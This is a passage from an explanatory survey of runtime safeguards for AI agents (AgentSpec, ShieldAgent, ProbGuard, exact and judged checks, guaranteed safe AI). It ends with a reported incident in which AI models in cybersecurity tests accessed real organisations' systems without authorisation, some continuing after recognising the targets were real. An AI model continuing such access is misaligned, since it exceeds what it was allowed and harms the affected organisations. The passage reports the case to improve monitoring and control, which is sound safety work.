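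Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2025), in *ProbGuard* (earlier called Pro2Guard), try to predict unsafe behavior before it happens. An expert defines a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The program counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 cases, which gives that step a probability of 0.168. The monitor uses these counts to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. The probabilities depend on both the agent and its surroundings, so replacing the language model can make them wrong even if the kitchen stays the same.

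| System | Prevention | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Flagged 333 of 422 planned code executions; stopped all hazardous household actions | 58 of the 333 flagged programs were harmless | 1 to 3 milliseconds per check, plus any wait for the user |
| ShieldAgent | Found 90.1% of rule violations | 4.8% of safe runs | 31 to 34 seconds per run |
| ProbGuard | Reduced unsafe household behaviour by 65% when it prompted the agent again, and by 94% in its strictest halting mode | None in driving tests at a setting that warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead | Under 50 milliseconds in households, about 100 in driving |

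The systems faced different tests, so their results can't be used to rank them. Of the 89 programs AgentSpec didn't flag in the code tests, 58 came from two categories in which the agent hadn't written the risky code. Leaving those out, AgentSpec flagged 91%. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program leaks information indirectly, for example through its timing.

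Wang and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks. The results therefore show that AgentSpec reliably enforces rules written for known risks, but they provide little evidence of how well it protects against risks nobody anticipated.

The safeguards also reduced task completion. With AgentSpec, the household agent completed 54.26% of safe tasks, down from 58.62%. With ProbGuard's milder intervention, it kept 80.4% of its original task completion. When ShieldAgent supervised a web agent live on GitLab, a platform for software projects, the share of completed tasks that followed the site's policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke it.

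These systems also lack a safe set. A shield computed from an environment model blocks any action that could lead to a state with no safe way out, whereas a rule that checks one call at a time may intervene too late. For example, a travel-booking agent might charge a customer's card before a rule blocks the booking. The rules that allowed the charge and blocked the booking may each be sensible, but the customer has paid for nothing. An engineer can prevent this by treating the charge and the booking as one transaction, or by checking both before either runs.

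### Exact checks and judged checks

For some rules, a program can determine definitively whether an action complies. To enforce "no write outside this folder", it can resolve the file's real location and check that it is inside the permitted folder. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) applies checks like this to an airline customer-service agent. Before a tool call changes a booking, a program that uses no language model reads the database and confirms, for example, that the booking is eligible for cancellation. According to the paper, the checks recovered a meaningful portion of the cases in which the agent had silently left the database in a wrong state.

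Exact checks are also fast and repeatable. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that its checker adds less than a millisecond of delay. The checker made the same decision on each of the 2,975 tool calls whether it examined them afterwards or during a simulated live run.

An exact check can still enforce the wrong rule, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns against confusing determinism with correctness. For example, a rule may refer to information that a tool call doesn't contain. Depending on the software, such a rule either blocks every call or never takes effect. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules, and its compiler looks for this error. In one workplace-messaging test, repairing a single rule reduced successful attacks from 15 out of 105 to none, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

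Other rules, such as "Don't send confidential information", rely on a person's or another model's judgement of what a message means. ShieldAgent's logic is exact, but it will reach the wrong answer if a model wrongly decides that a message contains nothing confidential. Engineers must therefore measure the error rate of such a check, and that rate can vary with the kind of message.

Judgement can also enter earlier, when a model writes the rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Another was too broad and banned pouring any liquid, which would stop a household robot from watering plants. AgentSpec enforces these rules as exactly as handwritten ones, so a fast, consistent check is not evidence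 that the rule captures the requirement correctly.

It's best to replace a judged condition with an exact one where possible. "Send files only to addresses on this list" is cruder than "don't leak confidential information", but an engineer can test it completely. The rule will block some legitimate messages, so tests should include many ordinary tasks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

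### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

None of these tool-call rules comes with a proof about what happens in the world afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems used where failures would be very serious need such a guarantee. Their proposal has three components:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It is an environment model in the broadest sense, and it has to represent its own uncertainty.
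- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The shield for the drone grid is a tiny example of a pattern with three components: a world model (the grid), a specification ("never hit the building") and a verifier (the backward passes). Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this pattern to much more capable systems, and they grade each component by how much safety it would provide. For specifications, handwritten rules for limited properties are at level 3 of 7, roughly where AgentSpec fits. ShieldAgent is closer to level 4, where formal logic relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts.

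The proposal is most convincing for narrow tasks. If an AI system translates a program from one language to another, the specification can require both versions to behave identically. The world model then has to describe little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, which doesn't require a theory of human society. Even this narrower problem is unsolved in general.

Open-ended tasks are much harder. The world may be too complex to model adequately, but Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only 0.37. Raising it to 0.99 would require an ε of about 0.00001, and nobody knows how to establish such a figure for an agent that deals with the public.

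They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument falls short because a harmful plan requires good predictions along only one course of events, whereas a guarantee has to cover every relevant one. People may also be unable to inspect the system's predictions. Their third reply, which is stronger, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

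The other objection is that the specification is hard to write. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may fail once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept these difficulties but point out that most other approaches also need a formal objective. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system rather than each part, and using AI to propose and criticise specifications. Both could help, though someone still has to decide whether the final specification captures what people want.

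Progress so far has been in the components. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a priority but describes sound world models as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of agents in which people can verify the learned models, and cites early results such as learned models with a measurable error. For comparison, the risk-budget shields described earlier have all three components, but only for small simulated tasks.

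### A test environment that was online

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how a simple assumption about the environment can fail. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its Claude models had accessed the systems of three real organisations without authorisation during security tests. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation company.

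Anthropic found the problem in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In four runs, a model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while a newer model stopped once it recognised this.

In this case, a program could have run an exact check before each run by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine, and cancelled the run if the connection succeeded. A firewall that allowed connections only to the listed test machines would have enforced the limit regardless of the prompt or the model's reasoning.
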